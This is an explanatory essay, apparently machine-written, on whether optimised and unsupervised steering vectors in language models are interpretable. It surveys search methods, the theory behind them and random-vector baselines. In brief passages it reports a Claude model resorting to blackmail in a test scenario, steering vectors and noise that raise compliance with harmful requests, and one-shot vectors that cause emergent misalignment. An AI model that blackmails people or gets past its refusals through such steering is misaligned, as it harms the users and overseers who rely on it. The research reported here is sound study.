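# Are optimised and unsupervised steering vectors interpretable?

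## Steering vectors and what it means for one to be interpretable

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it runs, in order to change what it writes. The prompt and the model's trained weights stay the same. Researchers have made steering vectors for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and many other traits. They make most of these vectors by comparing texts that a person chose because they show the trait. They find others by numerical search, and then have to work out what the search found. It is an open question whether a vector found this way represents something a person would recognise or is an arbitrary change that happens to work. The question is hard to answer partly because people use "interpretable" to mean several different things.

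### The residual stream and the addition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading the current vector, computing something from it and adding the result back in. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream, and a final step converts it into probabilities for the next token. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream for later layers unless one of them cancels it, and the same is true of a vector that a researcher adds.

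Take a stream of three numbers instead of thousands. At some layer and position let the state be h = (4, −2, 1), and let the steering vector be v = (0, 3, −4). Steering replaces h with

h' = h + v = (4, 1, −3)

and the rest of the model runs on h'. The layer where the addition happens is the source layer. Researchers measure the effect at some later target layer, or in the text that comes out.

A vector has a direction and a length. The length, or norm (written R), is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which for v is √(0 + 9 + 16) = 5. Doubling v gives a vector with norm 10 and the same direction. Dividing v by 5 gives (0, 0.6, −0.8), which has the same direction and length one. A state's score along that direction is how far it lies that way, found by multiplying the state and this unit vector entry by entry and adding the products. The score is −2 for h and 3 for h'. It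 has risen by 5, the norm of v, and the part of the state at right angles to v is unchanged. The cosine between two vectors measures how nearly they point the same way. It is 1 when they have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, or orthogonal.

Whether a steering vector of norm 5 makes a large or small change depends on the norm of the state it is added to. The h above has a norm of about 4.6, so v is longer than the state itself. At a layer where states typically have norm 100, the same v would be only 5% as long as the state. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) notes that the scale of the residual stream in real models varies with depth and architecture, so it measures steering strength relative to the typical size of the state at the chosen layer.

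### Where the label comes from

The usual recipe starts from pairs of texts. In each pair one text shows the concept and the other shows its absence or its opposite. The researcher runs both through the model, records the activations at one layer, and averages the differences over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

This is a contrastive vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), an early version called *Activation Addition* used a single pair and added the result at one token position. *Contrastive Activation Addition* averages over many pairs and adds the result at every position as the model generates text. One common format for the pairs is a multiple-choice question written twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer.

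Averaging has a mathematical justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that, of all fixed vectors, the mean difference brings the "negative" activations closest to their "positive" partners in average squared distance. They also compared it with three alternatives on seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, and it had the highest accuracy on every one, from 62% on wealth-seeking to 90% on refusal. The theorem concerns only distances between activations, so the evidence that the mean difference steers the model's output well comes from the experiment.

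The most important property of a contrastive vector here is that it comes with a label. If the pairs differ in politeness, we can call it the politeness vector without inspecting its numbers. The label can be partly wrong, because if the polite texts are also longer, the vector will contain some length as well. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied this kind of contamination by planting a known feature direction in artificial activations, among other directions that acted as noise. The more cleanly the positive and negative activations separated, relative to their spread, the closer the contrastive vector came to the planted direction (a rank correlation of 0.91). In six real models and 38 datasets, the same measure of separation correlated at 0.76 with how well the vector steered.

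The same label can also fit several different directions. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven styles of prompt. The vectors pointed in noticeably different directions but worked about equally well.

A gradient search produces an optimised vector by adjusting its numbers until some score is high. For an unsupervised vector, the score is the amount of change in the model's later activations or outputs, and for a target-trained vector it is the likelihood of a chosen output. Researchers don't choose a behaviour before they search for an unsupervised vector. They name the behaviour afterwards, by reading what the steered model writes. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post that introduced such a method, describes a search that can settle on a different vector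 from each random starting point, in the hope that different vectors will bring out different behaviours. With a target-trained vector, the researcher knows which output the search rewarded, but not necessarily how the vector produces it. A vector that makes the word "yes" likely might work through agreement, politeness or something about that one word.

### Concepts as directions

The idea that directions have meanings goes back to word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language systems assigned to single words. With these vectors, king − man + woman gives a result close to queen. Interpretability researchers extended the idea to the insides of language models. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the strength of the concept as distance along that direction. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) puts the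 intuition as "Directions are the meaningful units".

A feature is a direction that the model itself uses to represent something. Not every direction is a feature, since any list of numbers of the right length is a direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces a feature's meaning to training, which shaped the model's parameters so that the direction affects its predictions. The best-known example of a feature is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening it makes the model write about the bridge.

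*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. The strong version has good counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute because a defender can always say that a failed case is not one of the features it covers. So we can't assume that a model represents a given concept as a direction, and we have even less reason to assume that any direction we pick corresponds to a concept.

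Even when a feature exists, it may not be the one a person would have looked for. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which classify using a weighted sum of the activations, were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones. They reached 99% when trained to tell the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"). This concept was easy to state once someone had thought of it. Braun cites AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go and developed concepts unfamiliar to human experts, as a reason to doubt that the right concept will always be easy to state.

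The main tool for listing a model's features has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label the dictionary's entries by reading the texts that activate them. They can then check whether a steering vector matches any entry.

Such dictionaries are incomplete, and researchers disagree about how good they are. One of Anthropic's had 13 million entries, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, but the model also had information about small coffee shops there, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features again. Confidence in the method fell in 2024 and 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, because different teams got different maps of the same model and features that had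 looked precise turned out to be vague. Some recent work goes back to the network's individual neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, quoted in *I Can See Everything*, estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Researchers therefore have no agreed list of features to check a vector against, and a vector that matches nothing in an SAE's dictionary may still be a feature that the dictionary lacks.

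### Four meanings of "interpretable"

In the weakest sense, a steering vector is interpretable if the steered behaviour is *nameable*, meaning that a person who reads the outputs can say what changed, for instance that the model now answers in Portuguese. This test needs a control, because a large enough steering vector will change any model's output and people readily find patterns in a handful of samples. A common control is a random vector of the same length, which *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses for contrastive vectors. For unsupervised vectors, *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that random vectors of matched length mostly produce dull rewordings of the normal answer, if they change it at all. A nameable behaviour is therefore some evidence that the search has found something unusual.

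One can also ask that the behaviour be *general*, meaning that it appears on prompts the search did not use. A search on a single prompt can find a vector that works only because of that prompt's quirks. Generality is a matter of degree. A vector found on one arithmetic problem may have the same effect on other arithmetic problems but no sensible effect on a letter of complaint.

A stricter demand is that the vector be *readable*, meaning that someone could tell what it will do from its numbers alone, without running the steered model. A person can't interpret several thousand decimals unaided, so reading a vector requires a tool, such as an SAE dictionary. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) complained that most interpretability methods produce objects, including vectors, that are "not immediately human-interpretable", and they trained a second language model to answer questions about activations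 in plain English. Contrastive vectors mostly avoid the problem because people know where they came from, but knowing that doesn't make the vectors themselves readable.

The last meaning is that the model *uses* the direction when it processes ordinary text without steering. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that the literature often conflates: that a concept can be decoded from the activations, and that later computation depends on it. A probe can establish the first without establishing the second. Steering shows that later layers respond when the activations are moved along the direction, but not that ordinary text ever moves them that way. Evidence that a direction is used should show both that the activations move along it when the concept is present and that the output depends on this movement.

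Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, comes close to supplying both. In one test scenario, the model acted as an email assistant and resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs. Activity along a "desperate" vector spiked as the model reasoned its way to the threat and fell back when it returned to routine emails. Turning the vector up raised the blackmail rate. Without any steering, activity along an "afraid" vector rose as the painkiller dose in a user's question increased from 500 to 16,000 milligrams.

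These properties can come apart. Suppose a search on one prompt, a request to explain how a kettle works, finds a vector that makes the model answer in rhyme. Answers to two hundred other prompts, on tax and football and gardening, rhyme as well. The behaviour is nameable and general. Now suppose that the state at the source layer has three coordinates and that the later layers produce rhyme according to the score

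rhyme = x₂ + 10x₃

Ordinary verse raises x₂ by 5. No ordinary text moves x₃ away from zero, so training never corrected the stray 10. A search for the smallest vector that makes the model rhyme will therefore put nearly all of the vector's length on x₃, where a push of 0.5 has the same effect as a push of 5 on x₂. The resulting state is off-manifold, unlike anything that ordinary text produces. The vector's cosine with the direction that verse uses is about 0.1, and no collection of texts would reveal what x₃ does, because none of them moves it. The vector makes the model rhyme even though it is neither readable nor used.

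Conversely, a model might consistently use a direction that people can't name because they have no word for the concept it represents.

### Three views of optimised vectors

On the *feature view*, the searches find directions that the model already uses to represent something.

On the *perturbation view*, optimisation and unsupervised methods find steering vectors that make the later layers produce a behaviour, even though the vectors don't correspond to any concept in the model.

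On the *many-directions view*, the behaviour is real, but the vector is one of many distinct directions that would have produced it, and it matters little which one the search found.

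## How the searches find a vector

The score used in a search partly determines which of these views fits the resulting vector. Most of the searches adjust the vector in small steps along the gradient, the direction that raises the score fastest. The searches differ mainly in the score they use, though one changes the model's weights first and extracts a vector afterwards.

### Maximising change at a later layer

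In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Andrew Mack and Alex Turner score a vector by how much it disturbs the model's later activations. The researcher supplies one or more prompts (often just one), a source layer, a target layer and a norm R. The search looks for the vector θ that solves

maximise Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖ᵖ )^(1/q), with ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the target-layer activation at token t of prompt i with θ in place at the source layer, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same activation without it. The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The procedure is:

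1. Run the prompt without steering and store the target-layer activations.
2. Draw a random θ and scale it to length R.
3. Run the prompt with θ added at every token position, and compute the score.
4. Compute the gradient, discard the part that would only change θ's length, take a step, and rescale θ to length R.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the score levels off.

The score isn't based on the text the model writes, so a vector that makes the model answer in Portuguese and one that makes it produce gibberish can both score well.

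The exponent p controls how strongly the score favours changes concentrated on a few tokens. Suppose one vector changes three tokens by 2 each, and another changes a single token by 3. With p = 2, the default, they score 12 and 9, so the first scores higher. With p = 4, they score 48 and 81, so the second does. Mack and Turner found that very large values of p tend to give vectors that either do nothing or produce gibberish. The researcher can also restrict the sum to certain positions, such as the last few tokens of the prompt.

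The usual choices for q are 1 and p. Setting q = p helps at the start of the search, when a random vector barely changes the target layer. Raising such a small change to a high power makes the score almost flat (0.1 to the fourth power is 0.0001), so the gradient is too small to guide the search well. Taking the p-th root restores the slope. When there are several prompts, q also affects whether the score favours a large change on one prompt or smaller changes on all of them. With p = 2 and q = 1, changes of 5 on one prompt and 0 on another score 25, while changes of 3 on both score 18. With q = 2, the uneven changes score 5 and the even ones score 6.

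The formula specifies a maximum, but gradient ascent only reaches a stationary point, where no small turn of θ improves the objective. Suppose the source layer has two coordinates and the later layers respond to two directions in it, a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). If θ has component x along one of these, the target layer changes by eˣ − 1 along a direction reserved for it. With R = 5, p = 2 and q = 1, a vector pointing along a has components of 5 and 3, and the total is about 147² + 19², or 22,100. A vector halfway between a and b totals only 15,000. The total therefore has one peak within a degree of a and another within a degree of b, and the starting point determines which one the search reaches. A third peak, where the total is about 2, lies directly opposite the halfway vector. A search that starts on that side stops there, because every small turn lowers the total.

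For this reason Mack and Turner run the search many times from random starting points. They can also require each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones, which they found useful for getting variety from larger models. But if the directions that matter are not at right angles to each other, the search can't find them all under this constraint. In the example, once the search has found a, the next vector must be (0, 1) or (0, −1). The better of these has a cosine of 0.8 with b, so the search gets close to b but can't reach it.

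A fixed vector pushes every token the same way. To let the push depend on the text, the same work includes a version that trains an adapter on the output weights of the source layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token position separately. This version uses the same score.

### Choosing R

For most of the examples Mack and Turner tried, an intermediate value of R gave varied but fluent text. They had expected a small R to do nothing and a large one to produce gibberish, and were unsure whether any value in between would be useful. They advise anyone looking for especially important directions to keep R small and use the computation for more restarts.

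R also affects which direction the search finds. In the two-coordinate example with R = 1, a vector along a scores 3.6 and the halfway vector scores 4.2, so the two peaks have merged into one between them. A search with that R would return a blend of a and b, and restarting it wouldn't separate them.

The *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day, two-person replication on the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, tried to choose R more systematically. It placed the source layer at about a quarter of the model's depth and the target layer at about three quarters, varied R, and used a second language model to judge whether the steered text was comprehensible. Comprehensibility began to fall at an R of about 0.55, and by 0.9 most outputs were nonsense. The replication also compared the completions that different vectors produced, using the average cosine between numerical summaries of the texts. This measure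 peaked at an R of 0.7 to 0.75, near the value picked by eye. The paper calls it a diversity score, but a higher cosine would normally mean that the texts are more alike, so it isn't clear what the peak means. Repetitive completions may also have distorted the measure at high R, as the paper notes. The comprehensibility curve is easier to interpret, but it can only show when R is too large.

### Deep causal transcoding

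The 2024 score measures how large the change at the target layer is and ignores where it points. Deep causal transcoding, a successor from December 2024, models both. Let Δ(θ) be the change in the target layer when θ is present at the source layer, averaged over the tokens of all the prompts. The method approximates it as

Δ(θ) ≈ Σⱼ αⱼ σ(⟨vⱼ, θ⟩) uⱼ

where each vⱼ is a direction of length one in the source layer, ⟨vⱼ, θ⟩ is θ's score along it, σ is a simple function, uⱼ is a direction of length one in the target layer, and αⱼ is a strength. Each term is a small rule: if the push at the source layer lies along vⱼ, the target layer moves along uⱼ. A hypothetical example would be a vⱼ for "the user wants something harmful" and a uⱼ for "refuse". The vⱼ become the steering vectors. The source and target layers are typically about ten layers apart, so the formula compresses a good deal of computation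 into a network with one hidden layer.

The obvious way to fit the formula would be to try many random pushes and record the results. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, a random push is almost at right angles to every direction that matters, so this would take an enormous number of trials. The method matches derivatives at θ = 0 instead:

L = Σₖ (1/k!) ‖Rᵏ T⁽ᵏ⁾ − T̂⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

T⁽¹⁾ is the Jacobian, a table of how each target coordinate responds to a tiny push on each source coordinate. T⁽²⁾ describes how those responses change as the push grows, and so on for higher k. The hats mark the same quantities for the approximation. A larger R gives more weight to the higher derivatives.

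The choice of σ determines which derivatives the formula can match. With a linear σ(x) = x, only the Jacobian matters, and singular value decomposition gives the answer by returning the input directions that the Jacobian stretches most, all at right angles to each other. This recovers the true directions if they are also at right angles and have different strengths, but otherwise mixes them. For a and b above, it returns (0.89, 0.45), which is halfway between them, and (0.45, −0.89), which is roughly their difference. It also can't return more directions than the layer has dimensions, though many researchers think that models represent more features than that.

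The linear method takes little compute. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand call it Power Steering and recover the top few directions in roughly 15 forward passes for each pair of layers. Their vectors did nearly as well as the 2024 method's on Qwen3-14B. In an earlier informal test on a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the vectors had no interesting effect at any norm. That test used the directions along which the 2024 score curves most steeply at θ = 0, which for p = 2 and q = 1 is nearly the same calculation. The two tests used different models and prompts, so they don't settle how much the mixing problem matters in practice.

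With a quadratic σ(x) = x², the formula matches the second derivatives. These can identify directions that aren't at right angles to each other, as long as no two are too close together. In principle, an algorithm can recover more directions than the layer has dimensions, but its running time grows with roughly the sixth power of the dimension. The practical algorithm is guaranteed to recover the directions only when there are far fewer of them than dimensions. A quadratic also gives the same result for v and −v, so it doesn't show which sign produces the behaviour.

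The exponential, σ(x) = eˣ − 1, has derivatives of every order and responds differently to v and −v. No theorem guarantees that it recovers the true directions. It is nevertheless the recommended version, because it uses the most information about the model and needs only ordinary gradients. Fitting it amounts to maximising

Σⱼ αⱼ ⟨uⱼ, Δ(Rvⱼ)⟩ − (a penalty for terms that resemble each other)

as long as R is small enough for the model's derivatives to describe its behaviour at that distance. For a given v, the best u points exactly where the change points, and ⟨u, Δ(Rv)⟩ is then the length of the change. The first part is therefore almost the same as the 2024 score. The difference is that the 2024 score measures the change at each token and then adds up the lengths, while the new one averages the changes first. If a vector pushes half the tokens one way and half the opposite way, it can do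 well on the old score and get nothing on the new one.

The algorithm for the exponential version, orthogonalized gradient iteration, works on all the vectors at once:

1. Start from directions found by a cheap version of the linear method, which looks at only 32 random combinations of the target coordinates.
2. Replace the v's with a set at right angles to each other that spans the same space.
3. Compute the gradient of the first part of the objective for every u and v.
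4. Discard the old u's and v's and put their gradients, scaled to length one, in their place.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about ten times, then solve a set of linear equations for the strengths α.

Most searches move only a small distance along the gradient, but step 4 replaces the vector with the gradient. This makes sense here because every vector has length one. At a stationary point the gradient is parallel to the vector, so the replacement changes nothing, and the algorithm searches for vectors with this property. It is not guaranteed to converge to one, but in practice it does so smoothly when it trains several hundred vectors together.

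Step 2 replaces the penalty by keeping the vectors from converging on the same strong direction. Unlike the constraint in the 2024 method, it doesn't force the final vectors to be at right angles, because each round ends with step 4, which can change the angles between them. In the two-coordinate example with R = 5, step 2 might leave the vectors at (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the second u already points along the target direction that belongs to b, step 4 moves (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), which is b, and moves (1, 0) by less than a degree.

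Training 512 vectors for ten rounds takes 5,120 backward passes, the runs that compute gradients. Computing the model's full Jacobian would take 4,096, one for each dimension of its residual stream. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a single prompt, the search produces 512 vectors in about 30 seconds on one H100 graphics processor. Producing candidate vectors is now easy, and most of the work is finding out what they do.

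The method also comes with a way to calibrate R. If R is too small, the Jacobian dominates and the mixing problem returns. If R is too large, the higher derivatives dominate and are probably noisy. The procedure draws random directions of length one, uses the Jacobian to predict the effect of a push of length R along each, and compares the prediction with the actual effect:

E(R) = Σ ‖Δ(Rv) − R T⁽¹⁾v‖²

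It then picks the R at which E(R) equals a set value λ. For example, if the response is eˣ − 1, the linear prediction is x, which is off by 0.005 when x = 0.1, by 0.7 when x = 1 and by 16 when x = 3. The aim is to pick an R at which the linear prediction is noticeably but not wildly wrong, on the theory that meaningful computation in a network happens where its response is nonlinear. The same R is used for both the search and the steering. A λ of 0.5 worked across several models of about 7 billion parameters with ten layers between source and target, but this is an early rule of thumb. Someone must also now choose λ instead of R, although λ may need less adjustment from model to model.

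### Training adapters to change the output

Another unsupervised search scores the model's output probabilities and adjusts its weights. It attaches a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small trainable addition to the weights, to each of the 48 layers of Qwen1.5-14B. The training minimises

L = −α KL(P, Q) + β NLL, with α = 1.1 and β = 0.3

P is the original model's probabilities for the next token and Q is the adapted model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ, so the first term pushes the adapted model away from the original. With this term alone, the adapted model produced gibberish, since one way to differ from the original is to spread probability over the whole vocabulary. The second term, a negative log likelihood (NLL), is a penalty on a token drawn from Q, and it is larger the less likely Q made that token. The penalty averages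 6.9 if Q spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 tokens, but only 0.7 if Q splits it evenly between two. The term therefore favours confident predictions, regardless of which tokens are predicted.

Training makes one pass through 384 prompts, generating up to 128 tokens for each. The prompts imitate settings such as anonymous forum comments, to draw the model away from its usual assistant style. The search still has no target behaviour, but these prompts bias it slightly, unlike the ordinary question used with the 2024 method.

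The last step turns the adapter into steering vectors. For each layer, the method averages the difference between the activations with and without the adapter:

v = mean(h with adapter − h without adapter)

This is the contrastive method, but it compares two models instead of two kinds of text. The average keeps only the part of the adapter's effect that stays the same across prompts and tokens. If an adapter makes the model blunt on some subjects and gentle on others, its effects could average out to almost nothing, even though the behaviour is easy to describe. So when a vector fails to reproduce its adapter's behaviour, the reason may only be that the adapter's effect varies across prompts and tokens.

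### Training towards a chosen text

Target-trained vectors start from an output that someone wants. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, describe the plainest objective, which is the one used in ordinary language-model training. For a prompt x and a target text y with k tokens, the search minimises

L = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁, steered by v), for j from 1 to k

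At each position, the search gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the target and measures the probability of the next one. The model never generates its own text during the search, so a vector's high score on the target doesn't show what the model would write on its own with that vector.

This search can run on a single example. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) mentions early work by Subramani and colleagues that found a separate vector for each target sentence, with which the model reproduced the sentence almost perfectly. A vector like that may hold little more than one sentence. This is a problem for anyone who wants a general behaviour, because even after the vector has captured a general feature of the target, such as rhyme, the search can still lower the loss by making the target's exact words more likely.

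*One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* deals with this by aiming at a set probability. Its author trained vectors on Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, each on a single prompt and a single piece of code that the model wouldn't normally write in response. The author first measured how likely the unsteered model was to write the code when a different prompt, x′, explicitly asked for it. The search then minimised

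L = (log p(y | x, steered by v) − c log p(y | x′))²

where c is a fixed fraction. Suppose the second term comes to −20. A vector that gives the target a log probability of −35 has a loss of 15², or 225. The loss falls to zero at −20 and is back at 225 if the log probability reaches −5. The author calls this "satisficing", a word for settling for what is good enough. In the author's experience it brought out more general behaviour without promoting the exact snippet too strongly. The loss limits how hard the search pushes, but many different vectors can reach the set probability, and nothing in the formula prefers the general ones.

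### Training on preferences

Cao and colleagues' method, Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO), uses many examples and gives the search both something to aim for and something to avoid. They developed it after finding a weakness in contrastive vectors built from multiple-choice letters. In one case, they followed a question with the letter of its wealth-seeking answer, applied the wealth-seeking vector and let the model continue, but it recommended acting honestly. The activation at the letter evidently didn't capture what the model would write next, so they trained on complete answers.

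Each training example has a question q, a reply r_T that shows the target behaviour and a reply r_O that shows the opposite. The search starts from v = 0. At each step it picks d = 1 or d = −1 at random and adds dv to the activations. It then measures how much this has changed the log probability of each reply:

g_T = log p(r_T | q, steered by dv) − log p(r_T | q)

g_O = log p(r_O | q, steered by dv) − log p(r_O | q)

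The loss is −log s(dβ(g_T − g_O)), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1 is a common setting. At the start, g_T and g_O are both zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that, after some training, adding v raises the target reply's log probability from −50 to −45 and lowers the opposite reply's from −40 to −43. Then g_T − g_O = 8 and the loss falls to 0.37. When d is −1, v is subtracted, and the loss falls if this makes the opposite reply more likely relative to the target reply. Training on both cases favours a vector that works in both directions. A vector that makes the target reply more likely when added but has no effect when subtracted lowers the loss only when d is 1.

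The loss also flattens out. By the time g_T − g_O reaches 50 it is below 0.01, and there is little left to gain. Wu and colleagues point out that BiPO measures everything relative to the unsteered model, which tends to keep the steered model close to its original habits. They suspect that this makes it weak at producing drastic behaviour, such as bringing the Golden Gate Bridge into answers about programming. Their own loss, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison and gives extra weight to replies that the original model finds unlikely. It also treats suppression differently. Instead of subtracting the vector, it removes whatever positive component the activation has along the vector's direction:

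h' = h − (max(0, h · v) / ‖v‖²) v

This could matter for interpretation, because a direction can do well on this half of the loss only if it carries something in unsteered activations that helps the model produce the concept. If the activations never had a positive component along v, removing that component would change nothing. BiPO does not require this of its vectors.

Preference training also leaves choices for the researcher to make after seeing results. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used BiPO to make two Llama models more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The researchers trained 32 vectors at various layers, tested them after 10, 15 and 20 passes through the data, and found that the middle layers worked best. The loss already selects for steering strength, and a researcher who picks the best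 vector from a set like this selects for it again.

A contrastive vector can also be seen as one step of a search. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates how a single step of gradient descent on a few examples would change the model's activations, and adds that change without training anything. In the simplest version, the steering vector is the average gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. The paper shows that the contrastive mean difference is a special case, in which the loss rewards distance between the positive and negative activations. That loss depends only on the activations that the texts produce. BiPO takes many steps on a loss that depends on the model's output, so its vector can move towards anything that affects the output, even if the example texts don't differ along it.

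The searches compare as follows.

| Search | What the researcher specifies | What the search is free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 method (Mack and Turner) | Prompts, source and target layers, R, p and q | The behaviour, the direction, and how the later activations change |
| Deep causal transcoding | Prompts, two layers, the number of vectors, σ and λ | The behaviours, and a source and target direction for each |
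| Power Steering (Ayyub and Strand) | A prompt, two layers and the number of vectors | The behaviours and the directions, which must be at right angles |
| Adapters with KL divergence | Prompts, and the weight on confident predictions | The behaviour and the weight changes; averaging then fixes the vectors |
| Likelihood of one example | A prompt and an exact target text | Which properties of the text the vector promotes, and by what route |
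| Satisficing loss | The same, plus a log probability to aim at | The same, with no reward for overshooting |
| BiPO (Cao and colleagues) | Many pairs of opposite replies, a layer and β | Which of the differences between the replies to use, and the vector's direction and length |

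## The case that the vectors are features the model already uses

Trained networks damp most disturbances to their activations as they pass through the layers. Mack argues that when a small push grows instead, this is because it lies along directions that later layers use. The search would then find features because pushes in those directions are not damped.

### Damping and the high-impact principle

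Geometry accounts for part of the damping. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any direction chosen in advance. Adding a random vector of norm 10 therefore changes the state's component along that direction by about 0.16, while adding a vector of the same norm that points along it changes the component by 10. A space this large can also hold a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. So, as *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* notes, a random vector is unlikely to overlap much with any feature, even if the model has a great many.

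Training adds to the effect. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, ran a small GPT-2 model on snippets of web text and rotated an early activation towards random directions. The model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random artificial activation with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, found in a larger GPT-2 that each layer between the altered activation and the measurement damps the change further. The damping disappeared when they held the MLP outputs fixed, but holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference.

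In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) report that randomly initialised models don't have these stable regions, and that the boundaries between regions become sharper with more training and in larger models. This helps Mack's argument, because if untrained networks damped disturbances in the same way, the exceptions would reveal little about what a model had learned.

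Mack turns the argument into a rule for finding features: "High-impact features are structurally important". By this rule, a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length must matter, because the size of the effect is evidence that later computation uses it. SAE training only rewards representing features that are active in the training texts. A search for high-impact vectors could find a feature that those texts never activate, using a single prompt. Mack considers this an advantage for predicting how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

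Mack offers the rule as a hypothesis and doesn't test it extensively. One test would be whether the method works better on networks trained with more random noise in their activations. Those networks should damp ordinary disturbances more strongly, which should make the exceptions easier to find.

### Comparisons with random vectors

The most direct evidence in the 2024 work is that random vectors of the same length as the learned ones mostly produced rewordings of the normal answer. Mack describes this as a subjective impression and gives no counts or blind ratings, though the notebooks include random vectors so that readers can check it. Most learned vectors also produced rewordings. Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt that Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses, Mack discusses four as interesting.

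In most other measurements, random directions also do little at moderate lengths. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector with the same norm as an "anger minus calm" vector left the character of GPT-2-XL's completions unchanged, while one ten times as long noticeably shifted them. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane, and rotating within a plane made from two random directions had little or no effect in five of six models. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tried random directions on a range of tasks, and with ordinary linear steering they gave modest gains on only three.

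However, random vectors sometimes change a model's behaviour too. Across several models and prompts, adding random noise to the activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, random vectors also made the model more likely to admit that it had picked an answer because of a mark placed next to it, though learned vectors did this more often and with a much smaller norm. These results count against Mack's impression that random vectors have no meaningful effects at any norm, and suggest that the advantage of learned vectors is one of degree.

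A vector's effect can also be large without being meaningful. The anger vector changed the model's output tokens less than the random vector did, but its effect was easier to recognise because it consistently favoured angry text.

Whether a vector's effect is abnormally large depends on the random vectors it is compared with. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and Heimersheim and Mendel found that random directions matching this variation disturb GPT-2 much more than random directions drawn evenly from the whole space. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a result by Gurnee that used evenly drawn directions as its baseline. Replacing activations with an SAE's imperfect reconstructions changed the model's predictions more than moving the activations the same distance in a random direction, which suggested that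 the SAE's errors were unusually damaging. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that they were not when compared with a better random baseline. Heimersheim then became less confident in his own earlier finding that directions from one real activation to another are especially sensitive. Mack's comparison matches only the length of the vectors, so some of the learned vectors' advantage may come from lying in directions where activations already vary a lot.

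Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, made a more careful comparison that included vectors from Mack and Turner's search. They tested whether a model is more sensitive to a direction than to mixtures of that direction with another. This separates features from directions that merely have large effects, because each direction's own sensitivity cancels out.

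They rotated activations at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B and recorded how far they had to rotate in each direction before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. They repeated this for mixtures of two directions and summarised the results with an exponent k (their p, which is unrelated to the p in the 2024 score). An even mixture of two equally sensitive directions needs a rotation 2^(1/2 − 1/k) times as large as either one alone, so the rotations are equal when k = 2. The last column of the table applies this formula to the averages they report.

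| Directions | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vectors | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 6% |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 4% |
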